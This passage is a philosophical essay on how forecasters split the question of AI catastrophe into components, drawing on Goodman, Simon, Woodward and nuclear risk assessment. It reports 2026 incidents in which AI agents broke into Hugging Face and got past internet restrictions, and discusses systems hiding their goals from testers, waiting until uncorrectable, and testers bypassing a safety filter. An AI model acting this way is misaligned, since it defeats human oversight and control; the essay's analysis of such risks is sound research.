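A forecaster can also choose not to divide the question into components. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this approach in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at nearly every mental task. They argue that the end of a process can be easy to predict even when the path is not. Nobody can work out where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but anyone can predict that the ice will melt. A beginner playing chess against the program Stockfish can't predict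 the winning moves, but can be confident of losing. In the same way, Yudkowsky and Soares say, we can't know how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but we can predict that it would. The book includes a story of one such defeat only as an illustration, so a flaw in the story does little to weaken the forecast.

The reasoning works when almost every path leads to the same end. Physicists know this about melting ice from a well-tested theory and many observations, and chess players know it about Stockfish's games from its record. No such record exists for superintelligence, so the claim that nearly all paths end badly has to rest on arguments about how training shapes an AI's goals. A reader can doubt parts of those arguments separately.

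Sceptics can predict an end state too. They can say that nobody knows exactly how society will cope with advanced AI, but that it has coped with every other technology. The sceptics in the institute's project started from something like this when they assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Someone who refuses to list steps still has to choose between end states such as "misaligned superintelligence wins" and "society adapts". That choice largely determines the forecast, and it has no components for a critic to examine.

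The book's title gives one of the two components of a forecast of catastrophe. A reader who fully accepts it still needs the other, the probability that somebody builds a superintelligence.

Critics have mostly responded by adding the missing components. The philosopher William MacAskill and Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, both objected that the case relies on a sudden jump in what AI can do, which would leave people little chance to learn from weaker systems. Suppose a reader gives such a jump a 40% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 95% if it happens and 15% if progress is gradual. The risk from superintelligence is then 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.15, or 47%, which is still alarming but about half what the reader would estimate after imagining only the jump. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradual progress might not help much, because methods that work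 on systems too weak to take over could fail on the first one strong enough to do it. The dispute is therefore about whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, and a forecast of the end state alone doesn't estimate that.

Yudkowsky and Soares may prefer end states because they have seen chains mislead people, or because chains tend to weaken a conclusion they already hold. We can't tell which from their published arguments.

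### An experiment that could separate the two

Researchers could measure the effect of a cut with a *crossover* design, in which every participant uses both cuts in random order. Each forecaster would first give a direct estimate of the risk, mixed in with questions on other subjects. Some weeks later, half would estimate a chain of steps to catastrophe, and a month after that, a chain of steps to survival. The other half would do the same in the opposite order. The table gives invented results.

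| Group | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| A | Steps to catastrophe: risk of 4% | Steps to survival: risk of 10% |
| B | Steps to survival: risk of 16% | Steps to catastrophe: risk of 10% |

In the first round, nobody has an earlier total from either chain to remember, so the 12-point difference between the groups measures the effect of the cut. In the second round, people move towards their earlier answers. A researcher who averaged both rounds would get 7% for the catastrophe chain and 13% for the survival chain, which is only half the effect. Carlsmith's and Soares's recuts are like a second round without a first round for comparison.

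Testing for selection would need another stage. The researchers could let forecasters choose and estimate their own components, then multiply the estimates for them. They would show a randomly chosen half of the forecasters their totals, and then allow everyone to add, merge or remove components. Seeing a total gives a forecaster no new information about AI. If the people who saw theirs revised their lists more often than the others, and the revisions moved their totals towards their earlier direct estimates, their conclusions would be influencing their choice of components.

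Some of those revisions would be improvements, because a forecaster who sees a strange total may realize they forgot a step. To find out how many, the researchers could ask a separate group who had not seen the totals to judge whether each change improved the list. They could also check whether forecasters whose totals matched their direct estimates left equally serious gaps in their lists.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment for AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute had suitable participants and plenty of their time, but its design couldn't have detected an effect of the choice of components. For each crux, participants gave the probability that it would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues then inferred the probability of catastrophe if it didn't. If they used the law of total probability, as is usual, the weighted average of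 the two conditional probabilities would equal each person's direct estimate of catastrophe, whichever crux they used.

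## Are there natural components in the world to be found?

Forecasters accused of choosing components to suit a conclusion could defend themselves well by showing that the components exist regardless of what anyone concludes. Larsen wanted something like this when he complained that Carlsmith's premises didn't feel "reality carving". The image comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates recommends dividing things "where the natural joints are" (in the 1914 translation) instead of breaking them like a bad carver. Philosophers now use "carving nature at its joints" to mean classifying things in a way that fits the world, rather than one that merely suits the people using the classification.

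Socrates's example of a natural division is the body's left and right sides, which a butcher separates by sawing down the spine. British and American butchers also divide a cow into different cuts, so even an animal can be divided well in more than one way. A possible AI catastrophe has no anatomy to inspect, so forecasters need some test for which divisions are natural.

### Why probability theory can't find the joints

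Probability theory lets a forecaster split the future into any set of mutually exclusive cases that covers every possibility. "Treaty" and "no treaty" qualify, and so do "the next president's surname has an even number of letters" and "an odd number". A coherent forecaster gets the same total risk from either pair, but the surname split is useless because the number of letters makes no difference to the risk. Choosing the split whose cases differ most in risk doesn't help either, because that split is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", with risks of 100% and 0%, which only restates the question.

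Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that the choice of words also affects what people can learn from past cases. Suppose a jeweller has examined 98 emeralds and all were green. Call a thing *grue* if it is green and somebody examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. All 98 emeralds are grue as well as green. By Laplace's rule, the starting point for Davidson's estimate of AGI, an emerald that nobody examines until 2030 has a 99% chance of being green. It also has a 99% chance of being grue, which for this emerald means blue. The jeweller can't accept both, and neither the rule nor the 98 observations give a reason to choose green.

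Goodman argued that we can't prefer "green" to "grue" just because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would define green as "grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise", so for them it is the definition of "green" that mentions a date. Goodman preferred the word with the longer record in past predictions, which he called the more *entrenched* one.

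Forecasters of AI face a less artificial version of the puzzle. Suppose testers examine 98 AI systems that people can still correct, and none seeks power. One forecaster describes the systems as "well behaved". Another describes them as "well behaved while people can still correct them, and badly behaved otherwise". Every test fits both descriptions. For the first system that people can't correct, Laplace's rule gives a 99% chance of good behaviour under the first description and a 1% chance under the second.

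Nobody has a reason to expect emeralds to change colour in 2030, but a system with goals of its own would have a reason to wait before acting on them. Entrenchment favours the predicate "well behaved", because people have long used tests of bridges and drugs to predict how they will perform in use. Applying that record to AI assumes that AI resembles bridges and drugs, and the two forecasters disagree about that. Agreeing on a reference class wouldn't help them, since they have already counted the same 98 cases.

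### Structure and clusters

Theodore Sider holds that the world has an objective structure and that some vocabularies match it better than others. His *Writing the Book of the World* (2011) opens with a universe full of fluid, red on one side of a boundary and blue on the other. People who sorted the fluid by a diagonal line across that boundary could make only true statements and still miss something about the universe's structure. The same is true of a forecaster who divides a question by the letters in a president's surname.

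Even if Sider is right that some ways of dividing up the world are better than others, a forecaster would still not know which ones. Sider, like David Lewis before him, looks to fundamental physics for the most natural properties. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, repeats James Woodward and Robert Batterman's objection that scientists have no final physics to consult and would have to rely on the intuitions of metaphysicians. Even a final physics wouldn't include "deployment" or "government response".

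Other philosophers start from the categories that scientists already use successfully, which they call *natural kinds*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* matches three views of these kinds to examples. Chemical elements suit the view that each kind has an essence, such as gold's number of protons. Biological species suit the view that kinds are clusters of properties. Psychiatric categories suit "promiscuous realism", the view that there are many real ways to sort the same things and the best one depends on the purpose. Richard Boyd, the main source of the cluster view, held that some mechanism keeps the properties in a cluster together. For example, interbreeding and common descent keep robins alike, although a robin may lack any one of the usual features.

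Carlsmith's "APS system" could be a cluster of this kind. If training a system on long and difficult tasks tends to produce advanced skills, planning and strategic awareness together, the term describes a real kind, and evidence that a system has one property is evidence for the others. But if developers can build systems that excel at science without making plans, the term groups properties that can occur separately, and "65% by 2070" covers several different forecasts. Researchers can test which is true by checking many systems for each property, so Boyd's view is more useful to forecasters than Sider's.

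Boyd (1991) discusses an objection by Ian Hacking, who doubted that socially defined categories can be natural kinds. People change their behaviour in response to how others classify them, which in turn changes the category. Labels for AI models can have a similar effect, because companies respond to them. A company that classifies a model as dangerous will probably restrict access to it. Models just below the threshold for that label may then do more harm than models above it, and a forecaster who counts the harm would wrongly conclude that the label is unrelated to how dangerous a model is.

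### Strong links inside parts, weak links between them

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, proposed a test for natural components that doesn't rely on essences or fundamental physics. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he calls a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its parts are weak, but not negligible, compared with the interactions inside them. His example is a building that loses no heat to the outside. The walls between the rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles.

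Simon describes the building with a matrix in which each entry is the rate at which heat flows between two cubicles per degree of temperature difference. The table shows a small version of this matrix, with invented rates for two rooms, A and B, each with two equal-sized cubicles.

| Heat flow per hour | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0.02 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0.02 | – | 1 |
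| B2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

The large entries form a block for each room, and the only link between the blocks is 0.02. Suppose the cubicles start at 30°, 20°, 16° and 14°. Within three hours the two cubicles in each room are within about a tenth of a degree of each other, with room A near 25° and room B near 15°. The difference between the rooms takes about 35 hours to halve, and after a week it is still about a third of a degree.

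Simon concludes that each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through their overall state, so one thermometer per room is enough. The rooms are therefore good components for forecasting the building's temperature. Cubicles A1 and B2 together would make a bad component, because within minutes their temperature depends on everything outside them.

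This is a much stronger result than probability theory gives, but the parts still depend on where the forecaster draws the line between weak and strong interactions. Simon's chemical example has bonds of very different strengths. If a chemist counts only the strongest bonds, the parts are molecules, and they get larger as the chemist counts weaker bonds too. Simon says that where scientists stop dividing a system is "somewhat arbitrary" in most cases.

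Simon also gives a reason to expect the world to have natural components. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, each build watches from 1,000 pieces. Whenever the phone rings, Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart, while Hora builds stable units of ten pieces and loses only the unit he is working on. If each added piece carries a 1% risk of interruption, he calculates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. Complex things that exist are likely to consist of stable parts, because those without them rarely get finished.

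That argument applies to cells and companies, which formed gradually and survived many interruptions, but not to an AI takeover, which so far exists only in forecasts. It may still apply to the organisations that would be involved in a takeover, and Simon thinks the boundaries between departments work much like the walls in his building.

### Four components in 2026

Forecasts of AI risk often treat capability (what AI systems can do), deployment, safety work and government response as separate components. In 2026, some shocks to one component took only weeks to affect others, faster than we would expect if the components were weakly connected.

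In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. In September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's limits on internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes the wider pause that followed.

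| Shock | Response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training on 18 August, and holds its largest run until 28 August | About five weeks |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack, 16 July | A US senator opens an investigation in early September | About eight weeks |
| An agent gets past internet restrictions, 20 September | By 25 September OpenAI has paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Five days or less |

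The Associated Press linked the September pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites, so the five-day figure may be too short. Either way, a capability that surprised its developer led to safety work, which interrupted the development of new capabilities. Deployment changed too. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October after it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

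Simon's test concerns how strongly components affect each other, and a fast response can still be a weak one. A two-week delay is less than 4% of a year's training and would barely change a forecast for 2050. The September pause could matter more, because OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

The table also lists only occasions when one component affected another, so it would make the components seem poorly separated even if they rarely affected each other. A fairer test would record every notable advance in capability over several years, including the many that led to no pause or investigation. It would then compare how often the other components changed in the three months after an advance with how often they usually change over three months.

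AI's growing role in AI research is better evidence of a strong link, because it operates all the time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that Claude, under human supervision, "led" less than 1% of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August (the August figure is reported in Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, 2026). Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact figures are uncertain. But if they are even roughly right, deploying a model inside the company helps produce the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor's stages put invention before products and adoption, but here a product is doing some of the inventing.

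Simon found a similar exception in economics. Most industries depend on only a few others, but consumption has strong links to nearly all of them, so he gave it a special place in the analysis. Capability may need the same treatment in forecasts of AI risk. A forecaster could estimate safety work and government response separately for each level of capability, instead of once on average. This would account for capability as their common cause, as in the earlier example of the pessimists and optimists about AI.

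Near-decomposability is harder to rely on for AI forecasts than for heat, for two reasons. First, forecasts for 2070 or 2100 concern the long run, when even weak links between components have had time to act. Second, heat flow is proportional to the difference in temperature, so a weak link stays weak, but some causes of AI risk may not be proportional in this way. A leaked password, for example, might do no damage for years and then a great deal once an AI system can use it. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a blog post about Simon's later work, points out that such causes are a problem for his view.

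### Parts that don't line up

There is only one sensible way to divide Simon's building into parts. In the 1970s the philosopher William Wimsatt pointed out that other systems have several such divisions, which may not agree. Dividing a piece of granite by chemical composition, density or electrical conductivity puts the boundaries in about the same places, because each grain is a single mineral. Dividing a fruit fly into organs, cell types and regions of the developing embryo gives three sets of boundaries that cross.

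The AI industry is more like the fruit fly, in that different ways of dividing it give overlapping parts. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop methods of training language models on human ratings, to make the models do what people want. The same methods made chatbots useful enough to sell. A forecaster who sorts activities by purpose would call this safety work, one who sorts by effect might call it capability work, and one who sorts by department might assign it to the product team. The divisions by stage, actor and barrier overlap in a similar way, so even if one looks natural, that isn't evidence that the other two are wrong.

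William Bechtel and Robert Richardson studied how biologists cope with this in *Discovering Complexity* (1993). Biologists often begin by assuming that a system has parts with separate jobs (*decomposition*) and assign each job to a part (*localization*). They then look for results that don't fit. In 1897 Eduard Buchner found that juice from crushed yeast could ferment sugar without any living cells, and he attributed this to a single enzyme, which he called zymase. Later biochemists found that fermentation takes a whole series of enzymes. Buchner's single-enzyme explanation was wrong but useful, because experiments could expose the mistake.

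Forecasters also localize, for example when they treat "the safeguards" as one thing that either works or fails. They can't rerun a loss of human control with one part removed, as a biochemist can rerun fermentation in yeast juice, but they can test smaller pieces. A developer could switch off one monitor in a closed environment and count how many intrusions the remaining safeguards catch. If the total is about the same as with the monitor on, the monitor isn't the only safeguard that can do its job.

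Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) gives a stricter test for whether something is a component, which he calls *mutual manipulability*. Changing the part must change an activity of the whole, and making the whole perform that activity must change the part. The hippocampus, a region of the brain, passes this test as a component of memory, because damaging it harms memory and remembering things makes it more active. Stopping the heart also ends a person's ability to remember, but recalling words makes little difference to the heart, so it fails the test and is only a background condition.

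Chip production, one of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten steps to transformative AGI, passes Craver's test because a shortage of chips slows AI, and progress in AI leads companies to build more chip factories. A natural pandemic fails because it could slow AI research, but progress in AI doesn't set off natural pandemics. The forecast must still include pandemics, though. If there is a 10% chance that one derails progress, the forecast probability of transformative AGI must fall by a tenth, whether or not pandemics are part of the mechanism. Craver's test is for explaining how something works, and a forecaster who used it to choose components would leave out real risks.

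### Choosing causal variables

Woodward focuses on causes and starts from the purpose of the inquiry. In his *interventionist* theory, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. A scientist who wants to explain something should therefore choose variables that make such changes easy to describe. Rice lists Woodward's seven criteria from 2016. The table restates them and gives a component of AI risk that would do badly on each.

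| Woodward's criterion | Component that does badly | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear what would happen if somebody changed the variable | "AI capability" | A system can improve at chemistry, persuasion or planning |
| Changing it has unambiguous effects | "Amount of safety work" | Some safety work lowers risk, and some speeds up deployment |
| Somebody could change it independently of the other variables | "Disempowerment" in Carlsmith's chain | It presupposes that AI systems have already sought power |
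| Once its direct causes are known, it gives no further information about variables it doesn't affect | "Monitoring fails" beside "shutdown fails" | One faulty model might run both, and the list leaves that model out |
| Its relationships are as close to deterministic as possible | "Government passes a law" | Companies may comply, move abroad or ignore it |
| Its relationships are stable when background conditions change | "Adoption is as slow as electrification" | AI systems might reorganise workplaces themselves |
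| The resulting diagram shows the real causal dependencies | Invention, then products, then adoption | The diagram has no arrow from products back to invention |

The problem with the entry on safety work resembles a known one in medicine. *Well-defined interventions and causal variable choice* uses the example of total cholesterol, which combines two main kinds with opposite links to heart disease. "Raise total cholesterol by 10%" could mean raising either kind, so it has no definite effect, and even a study without random error could not find one. "Raise safety work by 10%" has the same problem, and a forecaster can fix it by splitting the component.

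Badly defined variables can also mislead the statistical methods that scientists use to search for causes. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) proposes a way to detect such variables from data. To use it, forecasters of AI catastrophe would need many observations of their variables. They might get these for safety spending and product releases, but not for disempowerment.

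Carlsmith's chain of premises fails the independence criterion by design. The premises are successive steps in one scenario, so they can't all serve as separate causes that a policymaker might adjust.

The criteria also leave open how coarse the components should be. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that interventionist rules for choosing explanations pick ones that are either too low-level or so high-level that they are virtually vacuous. A forecast of AI risk could have either problem. Tracking every computation in every data centre would satisfy a demand for precise and reliable relationships, but at too low a level. "Something goes wrong and nobody corrects it" is useless because it holds in almost any circumstances.

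A more basic difficulty is that two sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well. Peter Spirtes showed this in 2007, and *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends the result to a general class of linear models. Eberhardt takes this to suggest that there is no "correct" set of causal variables, and examines how far possible interventions or a preference for simpler systems could help us choose one.

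A simplified example shows how this could affect a forecast. Suppose AI capability is 10, safety is 5, and the risk of catastrophe depends only on the gap between them. One forecaster uses capability and safety as variables. Raising capability to 12 while safety stays at 5 widens the gap from 5 to 7, so the first forecaster calls capability a cause of risk. Another forecaster uses capability and the gap. Raising capability to 12 while the gap stays at 5 requires safety to rise to 7, and the risk doesn't change, so the second forecaster says capability makes no difference. The two agree about every possible state of the world, and each can translate all of the other's statements into their own variables.

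Companies can adopt policies that fit either forecaster's variables, so asking what people can do doesn't settle which components are natural. A company with a fixed safety budget raises capability without raising safety, while one that refuses to train a stronger model until its safeguards catch up keeps the gap constant. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) derives causal diagrams from a chosen set of elementary actions, so the diagram depends on that choice. In one of its examples, an urn of labelled balls, the arrows between the numbers of balls follow from which actions count as elementary.

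Adding variables can also reverse a causal claim. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) uses the well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock hits first. Billy's throw counts as a cause in a model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, but not in a model that also records whose rock hit the bottle. The paper then builds an endless series of models in which each new variable switches one event between being a cause and not being one. The added variables improve the model of Billy's throw because they describe something that happened, but the endless series shows that adding variables doesn't have to converge on an answer.

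Philosophers disagree about how worrying this is. Woodward originally defined causes relative to a set of variables and later removed that condition from his most general definition. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends the original version, arguing that the theory's purpose is practical and concerns how people could manipulate things. Under either definition, forecasters can't get their components by listing the causes of AI catastrophe, because they need some components before they can make the list.

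### A risk model that claims less

Some builders of risk models don't claim to have found joints. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that monitors an AI system in use and attributes its risk to three components, with R for the total:

R ≈ R(datasets) + R(hardware) + R(models)

They call this an "operational decomposition" and use it to estimate risk, diagnose problems and give each component a budget. They explicitly don't claim that the components are causally independent, or that anyone could work out each component's share from the system's behaviour alone. The three-part version leaves out deployment, human oversight and outside tools, and they describe it as a deliberately restricted first approximation.

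Banerjee and Raju assign the interactions between components to the components themselves, in shares that depend on the rating procedure the user adopts. Suppose a dataset about viruses is harmless with a weak model, and a strong model is harmless without the dataset, but together they add 6 units of risk. The user could assign all 6 to the dataset, all 6 to the model or 3 to each. The total is the same each time, but a regulator who acts on the largest component would restrict the data in the first case and the model in the second.

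The model still contains a version of Simon's assumption. Each component has a hidden level of risk that changes slowly and depends on its own previous level, but not directly on those of the other components. The components can affect one another only through the system's observed behaviour and the regulator's actions. Banerjee and Raju suggest training the model on controlled experiments, incident investigations and studies that remove a component, so evidence could eventually show whether the system has been divided into good components.

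Rice argues that scientists mostly choose variables for which they have data, measurements and mathematical methods, a constraint he calls the "tyranny of availability". They are therefore entitled to say only that a variable is the most natural of those they could have used. Forecasters could be equally modest about their components. Components such as "a company releases a faulty product" appear in forecasts of AI risk partly because there are records of faulty products. There are no records of AI systems successfully hiding their goals, though that component may be important.

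### What the criteria rule out

Causal criteria rule out some choices of components. The number of letters in a president's surname, for example, fails nearly all of the criteria. A single component for safety work fails because its effects are ambiguous. Three safeguards that rely on the same monitoring model don't qualify as separate components because they are really one. Such faults give a forecaster a reason to change the components regardless of the total risk estimate.

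Dividing the problem by stage, by actor or by barrier can still work with some changes. The division by stage needs a link from products back to invention, and the division by actor needs a way to handle AI systems that do part of the developers' work. The division by barrier needs a component for whatever the barriers have in common. Even with these changes, the three divisions differ and would suggest different precedents.

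Simon's and Woodward's criteria also lead people with different questions to different components, and each set could reflect real divisions in the world. An official who wants to know what a new law would do by next year can treat government response as a separate component and choose variables that a law can change. A foundation that wants to estimate the risk by 2070 has to account for decades of influence among governments, companies and AI systems.

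## Can rules of good forecasting practice single out one cut?

Under the causal criteria, the choice of components still depends partly on the asker's purpose. Forecasters and safety engineers also follow more practical rules about whether anyone could check a component, find data on it or learn anything from it. These rules could settle the choice if they all favoured the same cut of an AI takeover question.

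### Clear questions

Ronald Howard, who helped found decision analysis at Stanford University, proposed the *clarity test*. A forecasting question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future but makes no judgments could answer it immediately, without asking what the words mean. "Will it rain in London tomorrow?" fails unless it specifies a weather station, a minimum amount of rain and the hours that count.

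Carlsmith's premise on high-impact failures nearly passes the clairvoyance test because he sets a threshold of $1 trillion, though the clairvoyant would still need a rule for deciding which damage power-seeking had caused. His alignment premise fails because whether aligned systems are "much harder" to build depends on what would have happened if developers had tried other methods. In the cut by actor, "the system has the wrong goals" does even worse, since nobody has agreed which facts about a system would determine whether this is true. The cut by stage does better, since "organisations adopt the products for important work" could become "AI systems approve most bank loans in the ten largest economies without human review by 2050".

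The clearer question also differs from the vaguer one, since AI systems could approve most loans without endangering anyone, or people could keep control of lending but lose control of the power grid.

The Forecasting Research Institute dealt with this problem in its *Conditional Trees* study. The researchers asked each interviewee for the probability that AI would cause human extinction (a fall in the world's population to below 5,000) by 2100, and then for events that would change that probability a lot. One interviewee suggested the development of an APS system, in Carlsmith's sense, as a warning sign. Question writers drafted several versions of each suggestion and compared how much of the original meaning each version kept, how it might resolve the wrong way and how much effort it would demand from forecasters. They ended up with 75 questions.

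One of the 75 questions concerns AI systems taking away people's ability to run their own lives. It resolves "yes" if, for example, AI systems freeze assets affecting at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. A badly designed fraud detector might meet the first condition without any AI system seeking power. Forecasters who use such a question must also judge how strongly it bears on extinction, so some of the vagueness moves from the component to its link with the outcome. Writers can clarify components in almost any cut this way, so the clarity test is more useful for improving components than for ranking cuts.

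### Components with data

Standard forecasting advice is to start from a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in past cases. This advice favours the cut by stage, because three of its four steps have plenty of precedents.

Components have data because something like them has already happened, so a forecaster who keeps only those components keeps only the parts of the question in which AI resembles earlier technology. Suppose takeover could happen through a cascade of ordinary product failures, with a probability of 2%, or through a system that hides its goals, with a probability of 8%. If the routes exclude each other, the total probability is 10%. Only the product failures have a record, and dropping the other route for lack of data treats its probability as zero, which lowers the forecast to 2%.

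Dropping a step from a chain has the opposite effect, because the forecaster then treats the step as certain. In the earlier example, the risk was 10%, the product of the chances that somebody builds the system, that it is misaligned and that its safeguards would fail. Nobody has good data on misalignment, but removing that step raises the result to 0.5 × 0.35, or 17.5%. This is the chance that somebody builds a system whose safeguards would fail, whether or not it is misaligned.

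Forecasters probably replace steps that lack data more often than they drop them. For example, they might replace "the system hides its goals from testers" with "testers miss a serious fault", for which there are records. If testers of ordinary products miss 5% of serious faults, but a system trying to hide would get past them 60% of the time, the replacement makes the forecast 12 times too low. The data rule therefore tends to move forecasts towards precedent, and so towards low risk, because no technology has yet permanently taken control from people. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, this will have made the forecasts more accurate. But forecasters can't use the rule to find out whether AI is ordinary, because following the rule assumes that it is.

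Tests of AI systems can supply some of the missing data. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) give the hypothetical example of testers who get past a model's safety filter in 30% of attempts, which an assessor could use as partial evidence for the step "the system circumvents its safety guidelines". They warn that such tests give only a lower bound on what a system can do, since failing to find an ability doesn't prove that it is absent. When the most relevant question is not the one with the best data, they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

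### Components that can be judged one at a time

A chain is easiest to estimate if each step depends only on the one before it. For steps X, Y and Z, this means that once the forecaster assumes Y, also assuming X doesn't change the probability of Z, so P(Z | X and Y) = P(Z | Y). The rule is a statistical analogue of near-decomposability, but it concerns what a forecaster needs to know rather than how strongly the parts act on one another.

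None of the cuts follows the rule well. In Carlsmith's chain, someone who assumes a trillion dollars of damage still needs to know how capable the systems are before estimating whether people can regain control. In the cut by barrier, the same monitoring model may be used for detection, containment and recovery.

The Forecasting Research Institute's study shows how badly forecasters can go wrong by ignoring such connections. Eight superforecasters estimated how much each of several events would raise the probability of extinction. Their average estimates were 13.4-fold if AI systems took basic freedoms from many people by 2030, 23.2-fold if AI unintentionally killed over a million people by 2050 and the world's response did little good, 1.9-fold if experts judged extinction-level pathogens to be feasible, and 2.4-fold if developers had to shut down an expensive system that was seeking power.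 If the events were independent, both in general and in the futures that end in extinction, these increases would multiply to about 1,400-fold. That would raise the group's average probability of extinction from 0.25% to over 350%, which is impossible.

Seven of the eight forecasters later considered the events together. Four yes-or-no events make 16 combinations, and each forecaster estimated the probability of every combination and the risk of extinction if it occurred. On average, the risk rose 10.7-fold if all four events happened. The comparison is rough, because one person's extreme answer can dominate the average in a group this small. But the events clearly overlap, and a forecaster who judged them separately would count much of the same danger several times.

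The average probability of extinction also rose, from 0.25% in the original survey to 0.94% in the one with 16 combinations. Two forecasters accounted for the change. One moved from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The institute suggests that they may have changed their minds because of events in the months between the surveys, or because they thought through the combinations. If the combinations were the reason, a finer cut raised their forecasts. Considering every combination also quickly becomes laborious, since six events produce 64 of them.

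### Complete lists and the experience of reactor safety

Nuclear engineers have long experience with lists that might be incomplete. In *probabilistic risk assessment*, they break down the chance of an accident using two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong, such as a power cut, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree, like the one for the car that won't start, works backward from a failure to its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to estimate the probabilities at the branches of an event tree.

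Suppose, with invented figures, that a nuclear plant loses outside power once in 20 years. It has two backup generators, and each fails to start 2% of the time. The fault tree for losing both generators includes independent failures, with a probability of 0.04%, and a shared cause such as a flood, with a probability of 0.1%, for a total of about 0.14%. If operators then fail to restore power in time in 20% of cases, the event tree gives 0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.2 core-damage accidents per year, or about one in 71,000 years. An engineer who forgot the shared cause would get one in 250,000 years.

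The Reactor Safety Study, which the American government published in 1975, combined the two kinds of tree on a large scale. A review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that such trees can't be mathematically complete (the *completeness problem*), and that analysts should aim to show that whatever they omit adds little to the risk. In 2011, an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima plant, and a tsunami much higher than the plant's designers had planned for then flooded most of the backup generators.

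Physics makes the problem more manageable for reactors. A core melts only if its fuel produces more heat than the cooling removes, so even an accident that nobody has listed must create that imbalance to melt the core, and engineers can search backward from it for causes. Nobody knows of a similar condition that every AI takeover would have to meet.

Wisakanto and colleagues keep both directions of analysis in their version for AI. Forward chains start from a system's abilities, knowledge and access and end in harm, while backward chains start from the harm. Assessors also imagine each ability in turn at its highest plausible level, with the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They estimate how likely each step is given the earlier ones and assign the result to a broad band of odds. The highest band covers odds between 1 to 1 and 1 to 10, and the lowest covers odds longer than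 1 to a trillion.

The method is harder to use for AI than for reactors because engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and a capable system might discover ways to fail that aren't on the tree. Wisakanto and colleagues compare such an AI to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They recommend leaving a buffer for unforeseen risks, and say that neither their method nor any other current one can fully deal with them.

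Their categories deliberately overlap so that fewer hazards escape notice. Assessors summarise several scenarios by reporting the highest risk level, not the sum. This avoids counting overlapping scenarios twice, but it makes the result depend on how finely an assessor splits them. For example, if five mutually exclusive routes to the same harm each have a 4% chance, each has odds of 1 to 24 and falls outside the top band. Described as a single route, they have a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and fall inside it. A reader who saw only the highest level could think the system safer because the assessor had been more thorough.

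*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a residual branch instead. It defines an AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of a civilisation, and then allows for permanent outcomes that happen without one. Its example is a gradual transfer of authority to AI systems, after which people can no longer take it back. By the law of total probability:

P(permanent outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent outcome | catastrophe) + P(permanent outcome without the catastrophe)

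The last term makes the cut complete by definition, since a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. If a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, the chance that it proves permanent at 20%, and the chance of a permanent outcome without a catastrophe at 1%, the total chance of a permanent outcome is 3%. Carlsmith's chain would exclude that last 1% if the transfer of authority never caused a trillion dollars of damage.

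The paper gives no figure for the extra term. Adding a branch for everything the others leave out makes the list complete, but it provides no evidence about how probable that branch is. The fault-tree experiments suggest that people will set its probability too low.

### Components worth asking about

A component is more useful if learning its answer would change the forecast. *Value of information* measures the average size of that change, weighting each answer by its probability. Learning whether an event will happen has little value if the event would transform the forecast but is extremely unlikely, or if it is likely but would barely affect the forecast.

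To measure a change of belief, the Forecasting Research Institute uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the probability of extinction moves from p to q, the divergence is:

D(q, p) = q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

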